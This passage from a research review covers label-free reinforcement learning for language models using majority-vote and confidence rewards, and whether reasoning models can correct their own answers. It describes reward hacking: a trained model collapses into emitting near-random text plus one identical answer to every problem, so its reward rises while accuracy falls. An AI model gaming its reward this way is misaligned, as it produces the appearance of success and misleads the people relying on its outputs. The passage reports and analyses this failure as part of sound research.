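Several groups go further and use the majority vote as the label in reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes many answers, and each one gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampling 32 answers per problem.

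Training without true answers worked well at first. With two of the three training sets, the model's best results on new competition problems matched those from training on true answers. Its accuracy roughly doubled at the peak with all three. With the third and largest set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed.

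After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward jumped because 32 identical answers always agree with their majority. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal because the reward measures consistency, not correctness. Training that fully maximized the reward would therefore end in this collapse, unless learning to solve the problems was easier.

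Stopping training early preserves the gains, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers suggest tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. This works, but it reintroduces external ground truth.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) later found the same pattern in other models when it tested the majority reward and a reward for the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, the majority reward failed in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on mathematics. The confidence reward failed in every model, and on mathematics it led Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to collapse after about 200 steps. Like the model Shafayat and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was already specialized in mathematics, so their early success may not carry over to general models.

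Rewarding the majority answer makes the model more likely to repeat whichever answer it already gave most often, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. This alone wouldn't cause collapse, where the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to interactions between problems, because an update on one also changes the answers to others. Collapse became more likely with more training problems and with starting models that were less certain of their answers. Removing the part of the update shared across problems prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

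*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small training sets prevent the collapse. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models that started out confident never collapsed, even with much longer training. But a model can avoid collapse and still be wrong, and when it is confidently wrong, a majority vote over its answers won't correct it.

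*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes push the model in a common direction. If they don't, they may largely cancel out while the useful part of the signal adds up. The same paper describes it as unsettled when label-free training works. Failures are also hard to predict. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, estimates based on the starting model could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but they predicted which runs would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse.

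### What reasoning models have changed

Some language models can now correct their own reasoning, contrary to the blanket conclusion of 2023 that they can't. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, objections that contained no information made Claude Sonnet 4.6 drop wrong answers far more often than right ones. In the *MarsRL* tests, revision helped DeepSeek V3.1 without special training for the roles.

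Other results resemble the older ones. Revision made the two untrained Qwen3 models in the *MarsRL* tests slightly less accurate, and Wu and Raghunathan's untrained Qwen3-8B soon stopped improving. Chen and colleagues say that even the most powerful models can't reliably check their own answers, but they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so their results are poor evidence about the strongest current systems.

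Some models that can revise their work without labels learned to judge it partly from labels during training. Developers commonly train reasoning models with rewards for right answers, which can reinforce useful checking. DeepSeek's proof critic also learned from experts' grades before it could work with a meta-verifier alone. The successes therefore don't show that models can improve without ever having access to ground truth.

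Reasoning models also correct many of their errors before giving a first answer. The errors left for a separate revision are mostly ones the model has already missed, so revision may fix fewer answers than it breaks, even if it rarely breaks a correct one. A model whose accuracy drops slightly after revision can therefore still be much better at correcting itself than GPT-3.5 was.
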